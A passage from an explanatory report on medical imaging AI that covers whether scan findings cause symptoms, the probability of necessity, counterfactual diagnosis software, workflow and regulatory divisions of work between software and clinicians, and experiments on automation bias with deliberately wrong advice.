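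At those rates, a clinician learns almost nothing from the presence of "an abnormality". Full-thickness tendon tears were more informative, since they appeared in 14.6% of shoulders with symptoms and 6.5% of those without. Even so, 75 of the 96 full-thickness tears were in shoulders without symptoms that week.

### How clinicians test a suspected cause

Clinicians have several ways to check whether a disc explains a pain, and most of them need more than the image.

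One thing clinicians consider is timing. If a scan from before the pain began shows the same bulge, the bulge is less likely to be the cause, though an old bulge can start to cause trouble later. A single MRI can't distinguish new changes from old ones, so without an earlier scan the clinician has only the patient's account of when the symptoms started.

The clinician also checks whether the location of the finding fits the symptoms. A disc that presses on a nerve root on the left shouldn't cause pain down the right leg. Each root serves its own strip of skin and its own muscles, so numbness or weakness should match the level of the disc on the scan. If the side or level doesn't match, the clinician should look for another cause, however bad the disc looks.

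In *Diagnostic evidence in suspected discogenic low back pain*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) review the tests for pain that comes from the disc itself. The bedside sign with the most consistent support is centralisation, in which repeated movements make the pain move from the leg or buttock towards the spine. Its likelihood ratio is about 2.8, which means it appears about 2.8 times as often in patients whose pain comes from a disc as in other patients. In one study they cite, 26% of 120 patients with chronic back pain had disc pain. For a patient from such a group, centralisation would raise the probability of disc pain from 26% to about 50%, which is useful but leaves the diagnosis uncertain.

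More invasive tests act directly on the suspected source. In discography, a physician injects fluid into the disc and asks whether this brings on the patient's familiar pain, often testing a neighbouring disc as a control. In a diagnostic block, the physician numbs the disc or a nerve that serves it and checks whether the pain fades. Both are interventions in Pearl's sense. The block comes closer to answering what matters to the patient, whether she would still hurt if the disc weren't causing trouble.

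Both tests can give misleading results. Anaesthetic can spread to other structures, and some people feel better after any injection. Zhang and colleagues cite a false-positive rate for discography of 9.3% of patients, with higher rates in a subgroup prone to physical symptoms of psychological distress. In a study of 40 patients that compared discography with numbing a nerve root high in the lower back, the two results agreed in only 46.5% of cases. Researchers have no agreed reference standard for disc pain, so nobody can be confident which result was right when they disagreed.

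Nearly every patient's response to treatment serves as a test of cause, but it is probably the easiest test to misread. Back pain often fades without treatment, so a patient who improves after an injection or an operation might have improved anyway. A treatment's failure can be more informative. If a surgeon removes the bulge and the same pain persists, the bulge probably wasn't the main cause.

Zhang and colleagues think the case that a disc is causing the symptoms is strongest when the symptoms, the level on the scan, the search for other sources and the response to a procedure all implicate that disc. Combining the evidence this way seems sensible, but they call for studies of whether it improves agreement between clinicians.

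### The probability of necessity

It is possible to put a number on "does the bulge explain the pain?" Take all the people who have both. The probability of necessity is the share of them who would be free of pain if they didn't have the bulge:

$$PN = P(\text{no pain, had the bulge been absent} \mid \text{bulge and pain})$$

This is a counterfactual, so nobody can observe it directly. Vlontzos, Rueckert and Kainz (2022), in *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis*, describe the usual way to calculate one. Analysts first infer the person's hidden background factors from what actually happened, then set the suspected cause to "absent" and recalculate the outcome with the same background factors. This requires a model of how the causes produce the outcome.

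Two assumptions make it possible to manage with counts alone. *No confounding* means that people with bulges would have had the same rate of pain as people without them, if their discs hadn't bulged. This fails if something else, such as age, makes both bulges and pain more likely. *Monotonicity* means that a bulge never prevents pain in anyone. Under both assumptions,

$$PN = \frac{P(\text{pain} \mid \text{bulge}) - P(\text{pain} \mid \text{no bulge})}{P(\text{pain} \mid \text{bulge})}$$

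In an example with invented numbers, 200 of 1,000 people have back pain. A bulge is present in 60% of those with pain (120 people) and 50% of those without pain (400 people). So 120 of the 520 people with a bulge have pain, or 23.1%, compared with 80 of the 480 without one, or 16.7%. The formula gives (23.1 − 16.7) / 23.1, or about 28%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Without their bulges, the 520 people would have pain at the lower rate of 16.7%, so about 87 of them would have pain instead of 120. The bulge causes the pain of the other 33 or so, who make up 28% of the 120. For a typical person in this group with both a bulge and pain, then, the bulge is probably not the cause.

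If monotonicity fails because a few bulges protect people from pain, 28% becomes a minimum. Some of the 87 people who would have pain without a bulge are then pain-free, so fewer than 87 of the 120 would have pain anyway, and more than 33 owe their pain to the bulge.

Confounding can do more damage. Suppose that half of the 1,000 people are young and half are old, and that bulges have no effect on pain at all:

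| Invented group | People | People with a bulge | Pain among those with a bulge | Pain among those without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 500 | 180 (36%) | 18 (10%) | 32 (10%) |
| Older | 500 | 340 (68%) | 102 (30%) | 48 (30%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 520 (52%) | 120 (23.1%) | 80 (16.7%) |

The bottom row is identical to the first example, but the true probability of necessity is zero. The association arises only because older people have more bulges and more pain. The bulge rates in these groups are plausible, since they are close to what Brinjikji and colleagues estimated for pain-free people in their twenties and at sixty. A program trained on the 1,000 scans and pain labels, without the people's ages, would find the same association whether or not bulges cause pain.

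The odds ratio in the invented example is only 1.5. With the published range of 2.3 to 3.6, and the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives between 49% and 65%. So although researchers call the association weak, the disc could still be responsible for half the pain among people who have both the finding and pain, provided that nothing confounds the association. That is a big assumption, because these findings are strongly associated with age.

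In the Finnish shoulder data, 21 of the 96 shoulders with a full tear had symptoms (22%), against 107 of the 1,108 without one (10%). The same formula gives a probability of necessity of about 56%. Most full tears caused no symptoms, but in a shoulder with both a tear and symptoms, the tear might be the cause about half the time. These are raw counts, and the participants with symptoms were also older on average and more likely to have had shoulder injuries and operations, so the true figure could be much lower.

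The number is also an average over everyone with the finding and the symptom. Clinicians use timing, location and the response to a block to work out whether a particular patient is in the 28% or the 72%.

### A program that ranks diseases by what they explain

In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (2020), Richens, Lee and Johri built this kind of reasoning into a program and compared it with doctors. The team was from Babylon Health, a digital health company, and University College London. They argue that diagnosis means finding the diseases most likely to be *causing* the symptoms, and that programs which rank diseases by probability alone do something different.

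Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among elderly smokers, so he is likely to have it, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. A good doctor would suggest a cause such as angina.

The team compared two ways of querying the same disease model, a network in which risk factors lead to diseases and diseases lead to symptoms. Each disease that is present has some chance of causing each of its symptoms, and a symptom appears if at least one disease causes it. The model is monotonic because a disease never prevents a symptom.

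The associative algorithm ranks each disease D by its probability given the evidence, P(D | evidence). The counterfactual algorithm comes in two versions. Expected disablement is the number of the patient's symptoms that should disappear if someone cured D and changed nothing else:

$$\text{expected disablement}(D) = \sum_{\text{symptoms present}} P(\text{symptom gone} \mid \text{evidence}, do(D = \text{absent}))$$

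With a single symptom, this is the probability that the patient has the disease multiplied by the probability that the disease was necessary for the symptom. Emphysema is likely to be present but unlikely to have been necessary for the symptom. Expected sufficiency instead counts the symptoms expected to remain if every cause except the disease were removed. The two versions gave almost identical results.

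The test used 1,671 vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. A separate panel of doctors wrote each vignette starting from a known disease, and other doctors checked that it was realistic. Each of 44 doctors then diagnosed at least 50 vignettes, listing as many candidate diseases as they liked for each one (2.58 on average). For each vignette, the algorithms had to return a list as long as the doctor's, and a list counted as correct if it included the true disease.

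The 44 doctors averaged 71.4%, the associative algorithm 72.5% and the counterfactual algorithm 77.3%. The associative algorithm scored higher than 21 doctors, tied with two and scored lower than 21. The counterfactual algorithm scored higher than 32. The doctors also had free-text case notes that the algorithms did not receive.

In the full rankings, the counterfactual algorithm placed the true disease higher than the associative algorithm did in 24.7% of the vignettes and lower in 1.9%. The gain was larger for rare diseases (higher in 29.2%) and very rare ones (32.9%). But when each algorithm could name only its top disease, the counterfactual algorithm's accuracy was just 2.5% higher, so the causal query helped mostly with the order of the diseases below the top one.

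The vignettes contained no images and presented symptoms as established facts, so nobody had to decide whether a pale patch was real or whether a disc bulged. More importantly, doctors and epidemiologists supplied the causal network and its numbers, including the link from angina to chest pain, and the program calculated what followed. The result shows that software can do counterfactual reasoning well once people have written down the causal knowledge. It doesn't show that a chest x-ray program could rank causes with a change of formula, because an image classifier has no such network to query.

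### Do clinicians supply the causation?

Richens and colleagues say that doctors diagnose by looking for causal explanations. If so, this gave the average doctor in their test no advantage over an associative algorithm that ranked diseases by probability. We can't tell from the scores how the doctors reasoned, and some may have matched patterns as the algorithm did. The doctors also lacked much of what clinicians normally use, because they were reading vignettes and couldn't examine patients or ask follow-up questions.

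In the Finnish shoulder study, surgeons with over ten years' experience examined every participant, and experienced radiologists read every scan without knowing who had symptoms. Ibounig and colleagues conclude that even with this information, clinicians can't currently tell the abnormalities that matter from the incidental ones.

Their main evidence for full tears is a series of adjustments. After adjusting for age, sex, education and region, full tears were 8.1 percentage points more common in shoulders with symptoms. Adjusting for other abnormalities on the scan reduced the gap to 6.7 points. The gap fell to 0.8 points (confidence interval −3.4 to 6.0) only when the team also adjusted for physical examination results.

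That last step needs care. The examination included tests that provoke pain or measure weakness, and a torn tendon may well cause both. If it does, then adjusting for those tests removes part of the tear's own effect:

$$\text{full tear} \rightarrow \text{pain and weakness on testing} \leftrightarrow \text{symptoms}$$

The result is good evidence that the scan adds little to predicting who has symptoms once a specialist has examined the shoulder. It is much weaker evidence that full tears don't cause symptoms. The participants also came from the general population and few had large tears, so they may differ from the patients surgeons usually see.

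The claim that clinicians supply the causal judgement seems right in that they can gather information missing from the scan. A clinician can ask when the pain began, press on the shoulder, numb a nerve, or wait a month and look again. Vlontzos and colleagues doubt that images alone contain enough information to identify causal links, though they think images can help when combined with medical knowledge. Software that receives only the scan therefore lacks much of the information needed to judge causes, however accurate it becomes at finding bulges.

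It is less certain whether clinicians use their extra information well. For disc pain, two of their most direct tests agreed less than half the time. The treating clinician may also never run those tests and instead accept the worst-looking disc in the report as the explanation for the pain.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

One objection is that medicine doesn't need causal understanding as much as this section suggests. The philosopher Alex John London has argued that much sound medicine rests on associations whose mechanism is unknown. If he is right, it would be odd to reject accurate software because nobody can explain how its scores relate to disease.

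As Boge and Mosig note, randomised trials support the use of lithium for bipolar disorder, but nobody knows which of several proposed mechanisms makes it work. Psychiatrists are right to prescribe it anyway.

However, an unknown mechanism is different from an unknown effect. The lithium trials tested an intervention, P(recovery | do(lithium)), whereas a classifier's score is only P(label | image). Comparable evidence for imaging software would come from a trial that randomly assigned which patients' scans went through the software and then compared the patients' health. A program that passed would deserve some trust even if nobody could explain its scores. That trust would apply to using the program in general, and a clinician would still have to work out whether the bulge it marked explains a given patient's pain.

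A missing explanation can also cause harm, as Boge and Mosig illustrate with scurvy. James Lind reported in 1753 that lemons cured sailors of the disease, based on what many consider the first controlled trial. It took another half-century for anyone to act on this, and the remedy then kept failing in ways nobody understood. Juice stopped working after boiling or contact with copper, and limes worked less well than lemons. Doctors argued about it for over a century, until the discovery of vitamin C explained the failures.

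A hospital that knows only that an imaging program worked in a trial can't easily predict whether it will work with a new scanner or a different mix of patients, much as a ship's surgeon couldn't predict that boiled juice would fail. Boge and Mosig seem right that we should first establish that the treatment or program has the effect, and then ask why.

### Predicting pain, and the missing experiment

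Software can also learn about symptoms directly. Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a program on knee x-rays to predict how much pain patients reported, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. Its output tracked the patients' pain better than the standard radiographic grade did. The program picked up something relevant to pain that the human grading scheme left out, which complicates a division of labour in which software finds things and people relate them to symptoms.

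A feature of a knee x-ray that predicts pain is associated with the pain but may not cause it. Programs have predicted from knee x-rays whether patients eat refried beans, so the images can contain information about a patient's life that has nothing to do with the joint. To learn whether the feature causes pain, researchers would have to change it, or find patients in whom it changed, and see what happened to the pain.

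None of these studies tests the situation clinicians face, in which they have a patient, a scan and a software flag and must decide whether the flagged finding explains the symptoms. Richens and colleagues studied software and doctors but used no images. The study by Ibounig and colleagues did include images, along with specialists, but it involved no software. Pierson and colleagues measured how well a program's output matched pain, but did not test what a clinician would do with that output.

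So far, there is more enthusiasm for "causal" imaging AI than evidence of this kind. In *From black-box to clarity in lesion diagnostics*, an editorial introducing ten papers, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) assert that clinicians need causal evidence and not just heatmaps. Most of the results they summarise are about accuracy or prediction, such as 89.23% on a nine-class chest x-ray task. The paper closest to the theme presents a model that predicts complications after doctors destroy lung tumours with microwaves, and its authors checked that the model's reasoning was causally consistent. The editorial credits the model with making it easier for people and software to work together, but reports no measurement of whether clinicians judged causes more accurately with it.

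To test this directly, researchers could give clinicians the histories and scans of patients with back pain, show the software's marks to a random half of the clinicians, and ask how likely it is that a particular disc explains the pain. If the marks raised that estimate for discs that weren't causing the pain, the software would be harming causal judgement even though every mark was correct. It would be hard to establish which discs weren't the cause, because discography and nerve blocks disagree so often. Researchers could instead use written cases with a known cause, as Richens and colleagues did, and attach real scans to them, but the causes of pain would then be much clearer than they usually are in patients.

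## How workflow and law divide the work

A hospital that buys imaging software has to decide who sees its output and when. Those choices determine which of the software's errors a person can catch. Regulators limit the uses for which companies may sell the software. The hospital's choices and the regulators' limits mostly concern whether a finding is present, and leave the treating clinician to judge its cause.

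### Six arrangements

In triage, the software scores each scan as it arrives and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every scan, and is the only one who can find a brain bleed that the software missed. But if the software leaves that scan at the back of the queue, no one knows it is urgent until someone opens it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites a simulation in which triage cut the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, but the longest waits could grow unless the hospital added safeguards. In one real deployment, the average wait for CT scans that showed a clot in the lungs fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes.

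Other software marks the images while the radiologist reads them. Only the radiologist can dismiss a mark on a harmless shadow, or notice a disease that the software wasn't built to look for. A tumour can still be missed if the software doesn't mark it and the radiologist overlooks it, perhaps because the absence of a mark was reassuring. The radiologist never recorded an opinion without the marks, so nobody can work out afterwards whether the software contributed to the miss.

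A hospital can avoid that problem by having the radiologist read the scan unaided and commit to an opinion before turning on the software's marks. This takes longer, but the radiologist then has her own opinion to compare with a false mark. If she abandons a correct opinion because of a wrong suggestion, no one reviews the scan after her to restore it. In a quicker version, the software compares the finished report with its own findings and alerts the radiologist only when they differ, so it gives no alert when both have missed the same thing.

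Breast screening programmes in many countries have two people read each mammogram, and software can replace one of them. In the "supporting reader" design, the software's reading counts as the second opinion if it agrees with the first reader's, and otherwise a second person reads the scan. A cancer that the software misses therefore depends on the first reader to spot it. If the first reader misses it too, the two agree and no second person looks. How often that happens depends on whether they tend to miss the same cancers:

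$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{reader misses}) \times P(\text{software misses} \mid \text{reader misses})$$

Suppose the reader and the software each miss 10 cancers in 100. If their misses are unrelated, one cancer in 100 is missed by both, but if the software misses half of the cancers that the reader misses, five are missed by both. A simulation on more than 280,000 examinations, also cited in the review, found that this design could maintain screening performance while removing up to 87% of second human readings. Another design keeps both human readers and runs the software afterwards, and an arbitrator reviews any examination that the readers cleared but the software flagged.

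Under referral, the software scores every scan and decides the cases with high or low scores, while a physician reads those with middling scores. The physician therefore doesn't see the scans that the software misjudges with a high or low score. A shortcut such as relying on the chest drain can cause these errors.

Some software goes further and clears normal scans alone. It issues a "normal" result for every scan below a cut-off and passes the rest to a radiologist, who can catch the false alarms but never sees the cleared scans. The invented program from earlier, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would clear 8,920 of 10,000 patients at 1% prevalence. Only 10 of those cleared would have the disease, but they are a tenth of everyone who has it. A missed patient with symptoms may go back to her doctor when they persist, but one in a screening programme has no symptoms to prompt a return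 visit.

Clearing scans also affects how clinicians judge causes. A low score doesn't establish that nothing on the scan accounts for the patient's pain, but a treating clinician could easily take the software's "normal" to mean that.

### Combining physicians and a model on the same x-rays

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these arrangements on one set of images. The study looked at acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure that kills about 40% of people who develop it. Physicians often miss it. One diagnostic criterion is opacities in both lungs on a chest x-ray, and physicians often disagree about whether an x-ray meets it.

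The team used 414 x-rays from 115 University of Michigan patients with failing lungs. Nine physicians, one of them a radiologist, rated x-rays from 1 (certainly not ARDS) to 8 (certainly ARDS), and the team converted the model's scores to the same scale. The team treated a rating of 4 or 5 as uncertain. The reference standard for each physician was the majority verdict of the others who rated the same x-ray.

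| Who decides | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Physician readings per 100 x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 0.808 | 0.727 | 0.838 | 100 |
| Model alone | 0.847 | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0 |
| Physician, or the model if the physician is uncertain | 0.824 | 0.735 | 0.856 | 100 |
| Model, or a physician if the model is uncertain | 0.869 | 0.796 | 0.893 | 21 |
| Average of the two ratings | 0.860 | 0.774 | 0.890 | 100 |
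| Weighted average (usually 70% model) | 0.871 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 100 |
| Physician, or a second physician if the model disagrees | 0.871 | not given | not given | 123 |

Referral works when whoever takes over a case is better at it than whoever gives it up:

$$\text{gain} \approx \text{share handed over} \times (\text{accuracy of the one taking over} - \text{accuracy of the one handing over})$$

The model was uncertain about 20.8% of the x-rays. On those, the physicians scored 0.698 and the model 0.596. The formula gives a gain of 0.021, which is almost all of the rise from 0.847 to 0.869. Physicians reported high uncertainty on only 5.6% of x-rays. The model did much better on those (0.794 against 0.626), but there were too few to make much difference. A few physicians were also confident when they shouldn't have been. Simply making software available for doctors to consult when in doubt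 may therefore achieve little.

The same figures imply that the model was right on about 91% of the x-rays where it was confident, since its overall accuracy was 0.847. It would therefore give the wrong answer on about 9% of the x-rays it settled alone, and no physician would look at those x-rays for this purpose. That error rate is still lower than the physicians' own, which was 19%.

The ranking of the best combinations is uncertain. The confidence interval for the model with referral (0.835 to 0.903) overlaps heavily with that of the model alone (0.806 to 0.887), and only 88 of the x-rays showed ARDS. The model with referral was more accurate than eight of the nine physicians, but the difference was statistically significant for only three.

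No physician in the study saw the model's output. The team combined existing ratings, so automation bias could not have affected the results, and the physicians might have reported uncertainty differently if they had known that a model would take over. Referral would not reduce the physicians' x-ray reading by 79%, because they also check these x-rays for collapsed lungs and misplaced breathing tubes.

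The study tested detection of ARDS, but a full diagnosis also requires a causal judgement that heart failure or excess fluid doesn't fully explain the state of the lungs. The physicians could see other clinical information, so their ratings may have included some of that judgement, but the study didn't score it. Farzaneh and colleagues nonetheless suggest that, with little physician involvement, a hospital could use the model's output to alert nurses and to set ventilators to smaller breaths by default, the recommended treatment for ARDS. The software's association would then lead directly to treatment, and the causal check would happen only if someone thought to do it.

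### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol argued in a 2025 editorial in Radiology that software and radiologists should mostly stop working on the same question at the same time. In Radiology Today, Rajpurkar says that radiologists who read with AI assistance sometimes show automation bias and sometimes discount valid findings, which he calls automation neglect. Showing radiologists more of the software's output won't help much if they can't tell when to trust it.

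*Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes three ways to divide the work. In the AI-first model, software does an early task, such as collecting the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist interprets the scan and the software drafts the report or suggests follow-up. In the case allocation model, software handles some scans alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest. A hospital could mix these models, for instance by having software read chest x-rays first overnight and radiologists read first when they are teaching.

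The AI-first model is the most interesting of the three for causal judgement because it could give radiologists a good summary of the patient's history, which they often lack and which would help them judge what a finding means. The doctor-first model leaves the interpretation with the radiologist. Only case allocation lets some scans go unread by a person, and most of the objections apply to it.

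One objection to separation is that a radiologist who never sees a wrong score can't correct it, even though she also can't be misled by it. Whether separation is better depends on how often radiologists who see the software's output correct it, compared with how often it misleads them. The Michigan results offer some support for allocation, but only from simulated teamwork. Topol himself says it is too early for a definitive assessment, and he and Rajpurkar call for pilot programmes to test their models in real clinics.

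*If AI Replaces Radiologists, Who Owns The Outcome?*, a blog post by the company Rad AI, relays another objection, that the work doesn't split neatly because radiologists check a whole study for many possible findings at once. This seems right about software that looks for a single disease. The ARDS model could determine whether an x-ray is consistent with ARDS, but someone would still have to open the image to check the breathing tube. The objection would be weaker if software could cover everything a radiologist looks for, but Rajpurkar says that systems able to handle the range of tasks of a senior trainee don't exist yet.

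The profession's resistance predates the editorial. Oakes (2020), in *Radiologists to FDA*, reports a joint letter in which the chairs of the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI until there was more rigorous testing and surveillance. According to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they also wanted the FDA to wait until supervised software was in wider use and had a documented safety record. The letter is now six years old and there are far more products, but Rajpurkar still described their use in American radiology as surprisingly low in 2025, so the condition about wider use may not have been met.

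The AuntMinnie column *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* accepts that autonomous reading will probably become viable, but argues that technical performance alone shouldn't decide when. It says radiologists add value by interpreting findings in context and deciding what matters for the patient. This is a good reason to keep radiologists reading scans with findings, but a weaker reason to keep them reading clearly normal scans if software can reliably identify those.

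### What American device law leaves to the clinician

Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations defines four kinds of imaging software that roughly match the first few arrangements above. Each definition includes an intended use, which limits what a company may claim for its product.

| Section | Kind of software | Intended use | What the definition leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 892.2060 | Diagnosis | Characterise a lesion already found on a scan as more or less suspicious for cancer | Decisions about diagnosis and patient management |
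| 892.2070 | Detection | Mark parts of an image that may be abnormal | The radiologist's own review, and any diagnosis |
| 892.2080 | Triage | Notify clinicians that a scan may be urgent, without marking a location on the image | The reading of every scan, since the software may not remove any from the queue |
| 892.2090 | Detection and diagnosis | Find, locate and characterise findings such as fractures | A complete review, and clinical judgement that draws on the rest of the image and the patient's history |

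"Diagnosis" has a narrower meaning here than in a clinic. Software under section 892.2060 estimates how suspicious a lesion looks, which is still an association between image and label. Software that cleared normal scans without a clinician wouldn't fit any of the four definitions, because in each one a clinician reviews the scan or makes the decision.

The definitions constrain companies much more than they constrain radiologists. Triage software is not allowed to mark where it detected a possible bleed, but a radiologist who knows that a scan was moved up the queue for a suspected bleed still gets a suggestion before looking at it. The definitions also cannot make a radiologist carry out the complete review that section 892.2090 assumes.

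Some medical software escapes device regulation altogether. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, Congress exempted certain decision-support programs in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. A program must meet four conditions to qualify:

1. It isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain other signals and patterns.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
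3. It supports a health professional or gives one recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition addresses something close to automation bias. If a recommendation is based on a published guideline, a doctor can look up the guideline and disagree. She can't do that with a pneumonia score, because the software computes it from a huge number of internal settings. But imaging software already fails the first condition, so a company can't qualify for the exemption by adding a good explanation.

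The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental move towards deregulation. According to the ACR, the FDA still oversees any function that analyses medical images to produce diagnostic recommendations, and generally still oversees online services that interpret scans directly for consumers. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, quoted in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, expects little effect on traditional radiology AI.

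The FDA's 2026 guidance loosens the rules for software that works from the radiologist's words. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes an example of a program that uses a radiologist's findings to propose a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, based on clinical guidelines. The FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion over such programs, which means it won't actively regulate them as devices. A health professional is supposed to review, revise and finalise the summary.

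### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, a tendency known in the article as automation bias. A separate article requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

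Readers who know about a bias can still be swayed by it. Article 14 doesn't require a company to show that readers catch any particular share of the software's errors, so a company might argue that a clear warning and a training session are enough. Technical standards could require more, but the EU postponed these duties partly because the standards were delayed.

Most imaging software counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a note from the law firm Taylor Wessing, the label applies to AI products that need an outside body's assessment under EU device law, as the vast majority of AI medical devices do. Manufacturers tried to change this in 2026, while the EU was amending the Act. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the trade body MedTech Europe, complains that industrial AI got an exemption and medical devices did not.

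The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the duties for AI in medical devices, including those in Article 14, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The new date is binding because the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Many products will be exempt from these duties for longer. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a model in the EU before the 2028 date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A radiologist in 2029 could therefore be using two similar programs, only one of which has to meet Article 14.

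The duties may also change before they take effect. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already provides equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 Commission proposal that would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. Hospitals that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. The Omnibus softened this duty, which previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

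### Who decides, and about what

None of these rules separates association from causation. They assign the final decision to a person, or require that a person be able to make it, but they don't distinguish deciding that a disc bulges from deciding that the bulge explains the pain. Section 892.2090 comes closest, since it reserves for the clinician a judgement that draws on the patient's history. Article 14 requires that people can interpret the output correctly, which could include understanding the difference between a resemblance score and a cause, but the article doesn't mention that difference.

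American law instead regulates software according to its input. A program that outlines the pale patch on the coughing woman's x-ray is a regulated device, even though it doesn't suggest what caused the patch. A program that takes the radiologist's description of the patch and recommends a diagnosis of pneumonia does suggest a cause, but under the 2026 guidance the FDA may choose not to regulate it. The FDA is relying on a professional to review the recommendation before it reaches the patient's record.

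## Experiments with wrong advice: how often readers follow it

The American exemption and the EU's Article 14 both depend on a person noticing when the software is wrong. Experiments test whether readers notice by showing them some suggestions that the researchers know are incorrect. Nearly all of these experiments concern detection, such as whether an aneurysm is present, rather than causal judgement.

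### Counting the harm

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing something that the software failed to flag, and a commission error is giving up a correct judgement because of an incorrect suggestion. To attribute either one to the software, researchers need to know how readers do on the same cases without it. The harm is the difference between two error rates:

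$$\text{harm} = P(\text{error} \mid \text{wrong advice}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{no advice})$$

Researchers can measure the unaided rate in the same readers, who read the scans twice some weeks apart, or in comparable readers. If they leave it out and count only how often readers agree with wrong suggestions, they will blame the software for mistakes that readers would have made anyway.

Most of the diagnoses that match wrong advice can be ones the reader would have got wrong anyway. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested software that reads slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without the software's prediction, four weeks apart and in random order. The prediction was wrong in 120 of the readings, which is what 15 cases would produce with eight readers each.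 The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120 (78%). This overstates how often pathologists deferred to the software, because in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also got the case wrong without it. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without the software.

The harm formula gives a modest figure here. Pathologists got 94 of the 120 diagnoses wrong with the software (the 93 and one other) and at least 81 wrong without it. The wrong predictions therefore added at most 13 errors, or 11 percentage points. They perhaps added none, since pathologists may also have got some of the other cases wrong when unaided.

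Another reasonable measure is the share of initially correct answers that the wrong advice overturned. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) used it to test AI agents, but it suits human readers as well. In the pathology trial, at most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses were correct, so the 12 that became wrong were at least 31% of the correct ones. Wrong predictions may therefore have added few errors overall while overturning a large share of the diagnoses that pathologists got right unaided.

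Even that figure needs cautious interpretation, because readers sometimes give different diagnoses when they see the same slide twice. Guo and colleagues counted 32 diagnoses that were right without the software and wrong with it, and in 20 of those the reader had not adopted a wrong prediction. Such changes were rare across more than 5,000 pairs of readings, but readers are probably least consistent on hard cases, and the cases the software got wrong were evidently hard.

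Some researchers still measure automation bias by counting agreement with wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation study with trainee radiologists, counted any answer that matched the software's incorrect suggestion, regardless of what the trainee would have answered alone. Even a reader who changes a right answer to a wrong one may not have been careless, because someone with good reason to think the software is usually right will sometimes make an error by following it.

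The pathology trial is also one of the few that tested something close to a causal judgement. In 129 of the cases, the pathologists had to decide whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there, and in another 160 they had to decide which organ a tumour had spread from. They named the right organ in 90.1% of readings with the software's help and 78.4% without it. The counts of wrong predictions above combine these tasks with two others.

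### Deliberately wrong suggestions

The most widely cited experiment with wrong advice included no unaided readings. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 means uncertain, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

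| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). In it, Dratsch says he was surprised that wrong suggestions affected even highly experienced radiologists.

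It is tempting to read the last column as the cost of wrong advice, but it's too large for that. Right suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, so the drop combines what they gained from right advice with what they lost from wrong advice:

$$\text{drop} = \underbrace{(\text{right advice} - \text{unaided})}_{\text{gain } g} + \underbrace{(\text{unaided} - \text{wrong advice})}_{\text{loss } l}$$

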